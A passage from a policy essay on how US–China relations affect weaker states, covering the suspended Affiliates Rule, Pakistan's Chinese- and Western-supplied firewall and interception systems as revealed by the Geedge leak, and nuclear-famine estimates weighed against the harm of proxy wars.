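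Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data, explains the ownership test with an example. If one listed company owns 35% of a subsidiary and another owns 15%, the subsidiary is restricted because their combined stake is 50%. If the subsidiary owns half of a fourth company, that company is restricted too, even though the listed companies' indirect stake in it is only 25%.

The rule was in force for six weeks. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, and Washington agreed to suspend it for a year from 10 November in exchange for Chinese concessions (National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025)). China put off new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need.

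The Affiliates Rule is still suspended. The September 2026 summit led to a two-month extension of the tariff truce (China Briefing, *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington*, 2026). On 5 November the Commerce Department filed a notice keeping the rule on hold until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China extended its own concessions four days later (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026). The Shenzhen talks that month produced no new agreement on advanced technology (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026).

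The suspension could affect a city like Nairobi if a camera maker's subsidiary bought American chips or software that the rule would have denied it, the company then made better or cheaper cameras, and an African police force bought more of them. That would be a clear case of cost shifting, because Washington would have given up a restriction on surveillance companies to settle its own dispute with Beijing.

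But each step is uncertain. The parent companies remain on the Entity List, and Kharon notes that using a subsidiary as a front for one of them would probably still break the law. Chinese manufacturers can also buy many of their chips at home. Hikvision's annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019, when Washington listed it, to about 92 billion in 2024, so even a direct listing did not stop its growth. African governments seem to choose Chinese systems mainly for their price and financing, which a rule about components might not change much. The effect on exports is therefore probably small, though nobody has measured it.

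The truce has not brought a general relaxation of controls. The Pentagon expanded its blacklist of Chinese companies in June 2026, weeks after the Beijing summit (Shi, 2026, *How will the Pentagon’s expanded blacklist of Chinese firms affect Xi’s US*). The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened controls further with its November chip rule (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

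A deeper détente could matter more if Beijing asked for its surveillance companies to come off the Entity List altogether. Washington has made a similar concession before. In 2020 it listed both CloudWalk and a forensic institute of China's police ministry over Xinjiang. It removed the institute in November 2023, just after Biden and Xi met in California, to get Chinese help against fentanyl.

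## Pakistan's surveillance systems and their suppliers

Pakistan's government uses foreign technology to filter the internet and tap phones. Its national firewall combines a Chinese system with parts from Canada, France and the United States, while its phone-tapping system comes from companies in Germany and the UAE. Because some suppliers come from the American or Chinese camp and others from neither, Pakistan is a good case for testing whether relations between Washington and Beijing explain the surveillance trade. Much of the public evidence comes from Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), a year-long investigation with journalists and technical researchers.

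### How the firewall works

The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, which regulates the country's phone and internet companies, runs the firewall, officially called the Web Monitoring System. The equipment sits at landing stations and exchanges where Pakistan's networks connect to the rest of the world. When someone in Pakistan opens a foreign website, roughly the following happens:

1. The request reaches the gateway as packets, small units of data that each carry a destination address. An ordinary router reads only the address.
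2. A device called a fibre tap passes the traffic to the firewall's servers, which also look inside the packets. Engineers call this deep packet inspection.
3. If the site uses encryption, the servers can't read the page. They can usually still see the site's name, because most browsers send it unencrypted at the start of a connection.
4. The software compares the name with a blocklist and breaks the connection if it finds a match. In December 2023 the list had 650,000 entries.

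A virtual private network (VPN) hides the site's name by sending all traffic through an encrypted link to another server, so the firewall also tries to recognise and block VPNs. Amnesty International found that operators can link a visit to a particular phone and SIM card, read unencrypted email and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic. Most of this doesn't need AI, since software can match traffic against rules people have written.

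### How the interception system works

Phone companies must install the Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS) in their networks to get a licence. An agent of the armed forces or the main spy agency, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), can enter a phone number to see the phone's location, calls and text messages. The agent can also see which websites the person visits, but can read the pages only if they are unencrypted.

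LIMS can tap more than four million people at once, or about 2% of the population. That figure is the system's capacity, not a count of actual taps, and officers could hardly listen to so many people. If one officer could follow 100 phones, four million would take 40,000 officers. AI could do most of this work by transcribing and searching calls.

The firewall can reach far more people, since it can filter the traffic of anyone who uses the gateways. Pakistan has more than 100 million internet users.

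### The evidence and the suppliers

Amnesty traced the supply chains mainly through commercial trade databases, which record shipments between companies. Pakistan Today's *Amnesty unveils global tech firms that enable Pakistan's mass surveillance* (2025) reports, for example, that the Emirati company Datafusion sent LIMS equipment to Pakistani phone companies between 2014 and 2024. The databases don't record how recipients used the products, so for that Amnesty relied on court records, interviews with journalists and telecoms insiders, and leaked documents from Geedge Networks, the Chinese company behind the current firewall.

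| Company | Country | What it supplied | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geedge Networks | China | The current firewall | None |
| New H3C and ELINC China | China | Servers, and their shipment to Pakistan | None |
| Sandvine, now AppLogic Networks | Canada | The original firewall | It was unaware of Geedge, and any reused hardware was off-the-shelf |
| Niagara Networks | United States | Fibre taps | It often doesn't know its end customers |
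| Thales | France | Licensing software for Geedge | Geedge is a client, but its product doesn't depend on Thales |
| Utimaco | Germany | Interception software | Answered early questions, but not letters setting out the findings |
| Datafusion | UAE | The monitoring centre where agents view intercepted data | Answered early questions, but not letters setting out the findings |

Inkstick's *Deep Dive* quotes Niagara's reply, in which the company also says its products mainly go to the financial, healthcare and energy markets. Amnesty contacted 20 companies and nine government bodies. The German and Canadian export authorities acknowledged its letters but didn't answer its questions, and Pakistan's government never replied. China's foreign ministry didn't respond to questions from journalists either, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great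 Firewall's censorship* (2025).

Amnesty says Geedge's machines won't run without the Thales component. Thales told journalists that Geedge's software doesn't need it and that Thales "has nothing to do with the surveillance function", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies* (2025). Both could be partly right, because a program that checks for a licence won't start without one, but Geedge could presumably have bought its licensing software elsewhere.

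The companies' nationalities are less clear than they appear in the table. An American private equity firm bought Sandvine in 2017, a year before Pakistan installed the first firewall. Datafusion grew out of the European company Nokia Siemens Networks. In 2023 the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise still owned 49% of New H3C.

### A Chinese system on Western equipment

Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023, and Geedge replaced its system that year. Early on, Geedge reused some of Sandvine's machines and kept Niagara's fibre taps. A Hamson, a Pakistani company that had received Sandvine equipment, helped to install and maintain the new system. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* lists two leaked documents with A Hamson's name.

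Reuse was easy because much of the hardware is general-purpose. A fibre tap, for example, passes on the same signal whichever company's software receives it.

Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) links Sandvine's departure from Pakistan to American sanctions, but the company had already left when the United States put it on a trade blacklist in February 2024. The United States removed Sandvine from the list that October, after the company had left several dozen countries and promised to focus on democracies.

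Pakistan's government may have chosen Geedge as its new supplier about two years before Sandvine left. Lantern's *Pakistan*, a set of machine-generated notes on the leaked files, cites a company timeline in which Geedge won a project in 2021 in an unnamed South Asian country, which could be Pakistan.

### What the Geedge leak revealed

Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, founded Geedge in 2018. In September 2025 the activist group Enlace Hacktivista published 572 gibibytes of files from Geedge and a related laboratory. Amnesty and its partners had already been studying the material for months.

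One of those partners, the digital forensics group InterSecLab, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country it couldn't identify. Geedge's products let those governments monitor mobile users in real time and set different censorship rules for each region. Some tools could locate people during protests or attack websites on demand. Geedge worked on similar systems in Xinjiang and other parts of China, and Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* points out that software updates can give foreign clients features first tested there.

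Data also went back to China. Geedge staff managed clients' systems remotely, and students at a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory had access to data on the clients' internet users, Global Voices reports. According to Lantern, one student project was to train a neural network to recognise VPN traffic, using a day of data from a database labelled with Pakistan's apparent codename. If the data did come from Pakistan, Pakistanis' browsing may have helped improve censorship software for other countries, much as Zimbabweans' photographs might have improved CloudWalk's facial recognition.

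But governments could censor without Geedge. Ethiopia cut off the internet in its Tigray region in 2020, and Lantern's notes suggest that Geedge won its East African contract only in 2022.

### Is the leak genuine?

The strongest evidence comes from Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*. They used the leaked code to build and run a copy of Geedge's firewall, and found that it shared distinctive quirks with China's Great Firewall, for instance in how it generated random numbers. To fake the leak, someone would have had to write a working firewall that reproduced those quirks.

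Cimpanu (2026), in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, reports that only one of the Great Firewall's three known systems for injecting false responses behaved like Geedge's code. This doesn't cast doubt on the leak, because China uses several suppliers.

Working code doesn't prove that the sales records are accurate, but other evidence supports some of them. Amnesty found shipments to Pakistan of the same type of server that appears in leaked screenshots, and Thales confirmed that Geedge was its client.

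Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (*Geedge Cases*, 2026) extracted 6.9 million website names from the leak and tested whether people in several countries could reach them. They recorded 113,796 as blocked in Pakistan and 3,131 in Myanmar. Both governments were Geedge clients, so the difference suggests that what people can read depends heavily on the buyer's choices. Some sites recorded as blocked may not have been, since a connection can fail for other reasons.

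The leaked names were also not a copy of Pakistan's blocklist. About 1.6% of them were inaccessible there, compared with 1.9% of the world's million most popular sites.

### What it costs Pakistanis

Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) quotes a journalist who came under severe surveillance after publishing a story on corruption. Officials went to people he had contacted, even on WhatsApp, and asked why he had called. He now goes months without speaking to his family because he fears the authorities will target them.

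LIMS can't read encrypted WhatsApp messages, so officials may have learned of these contacts another way. Other journalists reported attempts to hack their email and WhatsApp accounts, according to *Authorities' surveillance capabilities, including online*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

Pakistan had 21 internet shutdowns in 2024. The government can impose these without a firewall by ordering phone companies to switch off their networks. The firewall lets it block a platform or a VPN while banks and shops stay online. This reduces the economic cost of long-term censorship but doesn't eliminate it. In August 2024 Pakistan's software industry association warned that disruption it blamed on the firewall could cost the economy $300 million. The government blamed heavy VPN use, and the regulator pointed to a damaged undersea cable.

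Pakistanis also paid for the system. Dawn reports that the government redirected 5 billion rupees (about $18 million) from a technology research fund in November 2023 and approved another 10 billion rupees in February 2024 for the wider programme that included the firewall. It also mentions a claim that 5 billion rupees came from the Universal Service Fund, which is meant to bring phone and internet service to poor and remote areas.

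It is hard to measure how much the Chinese system worsened repression. The American organisation Freedom House gave Pakistan 27 out of 100 for internet freedom in 2025, according to IANS's *Pakistan's information environment defined by steady accretion of internet shutdowns, covert surveillance* (2026). Its scores before the upgrade were about the same, but such a broad measure could easily miss a change in who gets watched.

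### The law and the government's reasons

Pakistan's Investigation for Fair Trial Act of 2013 requires an agency to get a warrant from a High Court judge before tapping someone's communications. Amnesty says court records show that no agency ever obtained a warrant for information held in LIMS. In July 2024 the government authorised senior ISI officers to intercept communications under a 1996 telecoms law, which allows interception for national security. A 2016 cybercrime law lets the regulator block material on broad grounds such as public order and morality.

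Terrorism is a real threat in Pakistan, where the Global Terrorism Index counted 1,081 deaths from it in 2024 and ranked the country the second most affected in the world. Democracies such as Germany and the United States also require phone companies to make tapping possible, but their police normally need a judge's approval to listen to a suspect's calls. Terrorism is a stronger reason to tap some phones than to do so without warrants, and it does little to explain why Pakistan has blocked Wikipedia.

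The government has kept both systems since Amnesty published its findings. In July 2026 DRF USA warned that growing interception, spyware and web monitoring threatened journalists' privacy (Journalism Pakistan, *DRF USA report warns of expanding cyber surveillance in Pakistan*). In October the government moved to set up a new social media regulator (Daily Pakistan, *After NCCIA, Pakistan moves to tighten Social Media Control*, 2026). On 1 December the IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, told a Senate committee that the firewall continued to protect the country's digital infrastructure and that such measures were essential to economic stability (Radio Pakistan, *Cybersecurity measures essential to economic stability*, 2026).

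### Does the US–China relationship explain the sales?

The dates of the sales suggest that Pakistan's supply of surveillance technology doesn't depend on relations between Washington and Beijing. Amnesty International's *Sombras de control* (2025), the Spanish summary of its investigation, traces German and Emirati surveillance sales to Pakistan back to 2014, Canadian censorship technology to 2016 and American technology to 2021. These sales continued as relations between the two powers went from fairly calm to hostile. Chinese, American and French companies all contributed to Pakistan's new firewall in 2023, the year of the dispute over the Chinese balloon.

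Rivalry doesn't explain the sales well either. American fibre taps fed traffic to Chinese software in Pakistan, and a government arming its side of a contest would hardly want its companies' equipment inside a rival's system. Niagara's reply suggests the company may not have known about this use. The Pakistani state wanted to watch its citizens, and companies from at least six countries were willing to sell it the means or didn't ask enough questions.

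Removing one supplier also seems to change little, since the firewall became more capable after Sandvine left. But this is only one case, and a weak test if Geedge already had the contract. It doesn't show how well LIMS would work if Utimaco stopped supporting it.

### Could a joint rule restrict the market?

If Sandvine's departure made little difference because a Chinese company was ready to replace it, a rule that bound both American and Chinese companies might work better. Washington's blacklisting of Sandvine shows that pressure can change a company's behaviour. Washington and Beijing could also affect systems that governments have already bought. Geedge can make its software stop working when a subscription ends, and its staff manage clients' systems from China. If Beijing made Geedge cut off licences and support, clients could lose much of what they had paid for.

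But the two powers couldn't close the market alone. Most of LIMS came from Germany and the UAE, and ordinary servers and fibre taps have too many harmless uses to ban. Geedge's source code is now public, so another company could adapt it. A wider rule might also be weak. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that includes the United States, Canada, Germany and France, agreed to control some internet surveillance systems, but China and the UAE don't belong to the group, and each member decides for itself which sales to license. The German government refused to answer questions in parliament about export licences for the LIMS suppliers.

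Beijing would probably resist a strict rule because it uses Geedge's technology at home and promotes government control of the internet abroad as "digital sovereignty". A deeper détente might help Pakistanis rather than harm them by giving Washington a chance to ask for such a rule. So far, though, Washington has traded surveillance controls for other concessions, as when it suspended the Affiliates Rule in 2025 to secure supplies of rare earths.

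## What weaker states would lose if stability failed

Wars and surveillance systems already harm people in weaker states, but a war between great powers could harm far more of them. For countries outside the fighting, the worst result of a nuclear war would probably be hunger, because smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests around the world. Estimates of the famine's scale are very uncertain, but they are so large that even a small reduction in the chance of nuclear war could outweigh all the harm from the Cold War's smaller wars.

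### How a nuclear war could cause a famine

In August 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University in the United States, and her colleagues published a study of six imaginary nuclear wars in the journal *Nature Food*. Five were between India and Pakistan, and one was between the United States and Russia. For each war they worked through four steps:

1. Burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes the amounts, which run from 5 million tonnes in the smallest war to 150 million in the largest.
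2. The soot blocks sunlight for years. A climate model estimates the effect on temperature and rainfall. In the largest war, the world's farmland is on average about 16°C colder by the end of the second year.
3. A crop model turns this weather into harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. The researchers also estimated the losses of pasture and fish.
4. Countries stop trading food. Each country's remaining food keeps as many of its people alive as it can, and the rest have nothing.

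UCAR's *Nuclear war would cause global famine* (2022) estimates that global calorie production would fall by 7% within five years of the smallest nuclear war it considers, and by about 90% three to four years after the largest. Even the 7% drop would be bigger than any since UN records began in 1961. IPPNW's *Nuclear Famine* (2022), a companion report by an international doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, gives the death tolls.

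| War | Warheads | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
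| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Subtracting the warring states' populations from the total deaths gives a minimum for deaths in other countries. India and Pakistan had about 1.4 billion people in 2010, the study's base year. Even if all of them starved after the study's largest war between the two, more than a billion people would die elsewhere. The United States and Russia had about 450 million people, so a war between them would kill at least 4.8 billion people in other countries. If every NATO member and Japan are also counted as combatants, that minimum falls to about 4 billion.

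Distance from the war would give little protection. Xia and her colleagues wrote that their results were "globally relevant regardless of the warring nations" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2022). Harvests would fall most in the middle and high latitudes, where big exporters such as the United States and Russia grow their grain. Countries in Africa and the Middle East that depend on imports could therefore run out of food even if their own harvests fell less.

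The study did not include a war between the United States and China. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, so such a war would probably produce less soot unless Russia joined. Even with 150 million tonnes of soot, counting China as a combatant would reduce the minimum number of deaths outside the warring countries from about 4 billion to 2.8 billion, because China has so many people.

### Doubts about the soot and the trade

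The amount of soot is the most disputed part of the estimate. For the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, a committee of scientists traced the whole path from explosions to hunger and found serious uncertainty at every step. The National Academies committee calculates the soot from a fire roughly like this:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned

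Errors in these four terms multiply. If each true value were 70% of the assumed one, a war between the United States and Russia would produce 24% as much soot, or 36 million tonnes instead of 150 million. That is still about as much soot as in the fourth India–Pakistan war in the table, which leaves 2.1 billion people without food.

An error of that size is quite possible. An influential 2007 study assumed that cities contain 11 tonnes of burnable material per person. Later researchers estimated anywhere from about 3 to 38 tonnes across ten kinds of land use in Washington, DC.

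The soot also has to reach the stratosphere, where it can stay for years, because smoke in the lower atmosphere comes down within days or weeks. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 small warheads. They found that far less soot would reach the stratosphere, with much milder effects on the climate. Three scientists who later co-wrote Xia's study replied that Reisner's team had simulated a target with much less to burn than a dense South Asian city. *Extinction of the human species* reports both estimates without choosing between them.

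Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that the two sides have long divided by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly don't. Ross thinks the laboratories benefit from a strategy that severe cooling would discredit, because a country that destroyed its enemy's cities might then starve. That interest is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it isn't evidence of how high smoke rises. Many of the university scientists also want nuclear disarmament.

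The number of warheads may also be too high. The National Academies committee thought countries were more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them. The largest war it considered plausible involved 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in Xia's largest war. India and Pakistan have roughly 350 warheads between them, so they couldn't yet fight the largest of the five wars Xia modelled between them. The committee did no modelling and gave no death toll of its own.

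Later work has tested the estimates of crop losses more than the estimates of how much soot a war would produce. In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University used a different crop model and found that global maize production would fall by 7% after a war that produced about 5 million tonnes of soot and by 80% after one that produced about 150 million. These results are close to Xia's, but both studies assume the same amounts of soot. A UN scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

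For weaker states, whether countries keep trading after a nuclear war may matter as much as the soot. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes other research in which many of the famine deaths, and possibly all of them, are preventable if countries keep trading and adapt quickly, for instance by changing what they grow and eat. But this would take a great deal of international cooperation just after a nuclear war. Dozens of governments restricted food exports in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, when the shortage was far smaller than a nuclear winter would cause.

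### Comparing the two burdens

Cold War conflicts killed about 14 million people over 45 years in the part of Asia where most of the deaths occurred, by Chamberlin's estimate. That is about 311,000 a year. Suppose stability caused all of these deaths, and suppose a great-power war would kill 4 billion people outside the countries fighting it. The two burdens are then equal if stability lowers the yearly chance of such a war by

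311,000 ÷ 4,000,000,000 = about 1 in 13,000

If stability lowers the chance by more than this, it saves more people than it kills, on average.

How hard that would be depends on how likely the war is to begin with. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a 2019 paper on whether people could eat maple leaves after a disaster of this kind, cites two models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. At that level, stability would only have to lower the chance to 0.992%. If the chance were 0.1%, stability would have to remove about 8% of it. If it were smaller than 1 in 13,000, even perfect stability would save too few lives.

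We can't tell from history which of these is right. The world has gone 77 years without a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If the chance of one had been 1% every year, there would have been a 46% chance of a peace that long. At 0.1% a year, there would have been a 93% chance.

The other numbers are rough too, so it is worth changing them.

| Assumption | Deaths a year from stability | Deaths elsewhere in a great-power war | Reduction in yearly chance needed |
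|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 311,000 | 4 billion | 1 in 13,000 |
| Stability caused a quarter of the 14 million deaths | 78,000 | 4 billion | 1 in 51,000 |
| China is one of the combatants | 311,000 | 2.8 billion | 1 in 9,000 |
| Less soot, and trade continues | 311,000 | 200 million | 1 in 640 |

The second row is probably closer to the truth than the first, because many of the 14 million died before stability or in wars with local causes. A quarter is a guess, and the true share could be lower. The 200 million in the last row is also invented, to show the result if the critics are right about both the soot and the trade. In that case, the reduction needed is about twenty times larger but still less than a fifth of a percentage point.

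These sums leave out injuries, surveillance and the loss of homes, which would add to the harm counted under stability. They also leave out other damage from a great-power war, such as radioactive fallout and the collapse of trade in medicines and fuel. The National Academies committee notes that the effects of damage to ports and food production could spread through trade to countries far from the explosions, even after a war too small to change the global climate.

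Weaker states as a group therefore seem to gain more than they lose from stability, as long as it reduces the chance of war. Some of them could still lose badly.

### Does a net gain settle the matter?

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. By this test, a stable peace that causes 311,000 deaths a year but prevents more is an improvement, even if nobody compensates the losers.

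The economist Amartya Sen objected that if the winners do pay the losers, everyone is better off and the test isn't needed. If they don't, the losers have no reason to care that the winners could have paid them.

A better argument is based on each person's prospects in advance. Suppose stability lowers everyone's risk of an early death, including the risk for people who will later die in proxy wars. No one knows beforehand who those people will be. We accept vaccines for much the same reason, even though they very occasionally kill someone who would otherwise have lived. On this view, nobody has wronged the people who die in proxy wars, although they were unlucky.

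This argument works only if stability lowers each person's risk of death, but proxy wars concentrate the risk in a few countries. Angola shows the problem if we assume, for the sake of argument, that stability caused its whole civil war. At the low end of the usual estimates, the war killed 500,000 people in 27 years, or about 18,500 a year out of a population that averaged roughly 9 million. An Angolan's yearly risk of dying because of the war was about 1 in 490. The largest nuclear war Xia modeled would kill around three in four people. To reduce the average Angolan's overall risk of death, stability would have had to lower the yearly chance of nuclear war by about 1 in 360, or 35 times as much as in the first row of the table. Someone in Uruguay, far from any proxy war, would have gained from a much smaller reduction.

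The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that adding up gains and losses like this "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The Angolan who dies gains nothing from the Uruguayan's survival. This objection can't be complete, because almost every large public policy causes some deaths and prevents others, and a rule against all such policies would forbid vaccination.

In 2003, the risk philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offered a more workable rule. Everyone has a claim not to have risks imposed on them, but others may override that claim if the risk is part of a fair system that also works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also benefit from roads, and drivers must carry insurance. An arrangement that gives two great powers most of the security while a few poor countries suffer most of the proxy wars would be hard to call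 fair in this sense.

Nobody asked the people who bear these risks whether they accepted them. Anyone who didn't know whether they would be born in Angola or Uruguay might accept the bargain, but hypothetical agreement is weaker than actual agreement, especially when it was possible to ask. In 2017, 122 states did give an opinion by voting for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Ross reports that the prospect of severe climate disruption was an important part of their reasoning. They were rejecting peace through nuclear threats, though, and most would presumably welcome peace through negotiation.

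AI raises the question of consent again. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that a few rich countries and China are building the most advanced systems, while countries with frequent armed conflict and weak institutions would suffer disproportionately if those systems did harm. The paper urges people who care about those countries to use whatever influence they have over AI development. That influence would be more useful before Washington and Beijing settle the terms between themselves.

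The strongest objection, I would expect most readers to agree, needs no theory of consent.

The great powers could often have had stability without the harm to weaker states. Neither superpower had to arm Angolan factions to avoid a nuclear war. Stability with proxy wars should therefore be compared with stability without them, and a net gain over nuclear war doesn't excuse the proxy wars. This objection is weaker where stability and the harm can't be separated. If a rule that prevents a great-power war also makes local wars somewhat safer to join, giving up the rule to prevent those local wars could be a terrible mistake.

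Even necessary harm can create a duty to compensate. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong, but still owes the owner for the furniture. Similarly, a government could be right to accept some risk to weaker states for the sake of peace and still owe compensation to the people it harmed. The United States partly accepted such a duty in the Marshall Islands. Compensation is harder to settle after proxy wars, because several outside powers and local armies usually share the blame.

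### How local wars could bring on a bigger one

Kempkey and colleagues argue that local wars, which the comparison so far treats as a separate danger, probably make great-power war more likely, and that AI could strengthen the connection. They describe three pathways.

The most direct danger is escalation. Great powers back opposite sides in a conflict, and an accident or a promise to an ally pulls them into the fighting. Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute case, since a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could trigger America's defence treaty with the Philippines. AI could make escalation more likely if an autonomous weapon hit a great power's forces by mistake, or if events moved too fast for a great power to restrain the state it backs.

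Local wars can also damage relations between great powers more gradually. Military governments in three countries of the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, expelled French troops and turned to Russian paramilitaries. Changes like these leave rivals unsure which commitments still hold. Fake videos and other disinformation from a local war could make it harder for great powers to believe each other in a crisis.

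The last pathway is weapons testing. Armies see what works in someone else's war and buy more of it, and their rivals respond. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that local wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones in Ukraine seem to have helped defenders, and arms races don't always end in war.

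For the first pathway they use a simple formula, which in plain words is:

chance of great-power war = number of local wars × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance that this creates pressure to escalate × chance that nobody defuses it

The formula can be used with invented numbers to show how shifting costs onto weaker states could cancel the gain in stability. Suppose there are 5 new local wars a year, and the three chances are 20%, 10% and 5%. The yearly chance of a great-power war starting from a local war is then 0.5%. If the chance of a war starting directly between the powers is another 1%, the total is about 1.5%. Now suppose a new agreement halves the direct risk to 0.5%, but the powers feel safer and become twice as likely to join opposite sides in local wars. The risk from local wars doubles to 1%, so the total is still about 1.5%. Weaker states would suffer more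 proxy wars and be no safer from famine.

The Cold War is the best evidence against the idea that proxy wars could draw great powers into direct war. It included dozens of proxy wars, and none led to a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high but the superpowers managed it, sometimes narrowly. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. In 1973, during détente, a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours led the United States to raise its nuclear alert level.

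A record of zero escalations is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each of 50 proxy wars had a 2% chance of escalating, there would still be a 36% chance that none did. And the record is zero only for the two superpowers. Chinese and American troops fought each other in the Korean War, which began as a war between Koreans. China had no nuclear weapons then, so the case may be a poor guide to the present, but it is the only major war the two countries have fought against each other.

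Kempkey and colleagues are less confident that local wars raise the risk of great-power war by much than that they raise it at all, and they say the increase through direct escalation may be small. Proxies can even help great powers avoid fighting each other directly. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became far more dangerous when it invaded openly in 2022. AI might also improve early warning and help governments manage crises. The paper doesn't estimate the overall risk of great-power war, so it can't show how much of the benefit of stability local wars would cancel.

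Leaders who took seriously the risk that local wars could spread would have a selfish reason to stay out of other countries' wars, much as Schelling's reply to the stability–instability paradox implies. Both weaker states and the great powers would be in most danger if leaders wrongly believed that local wars could no longer spread.
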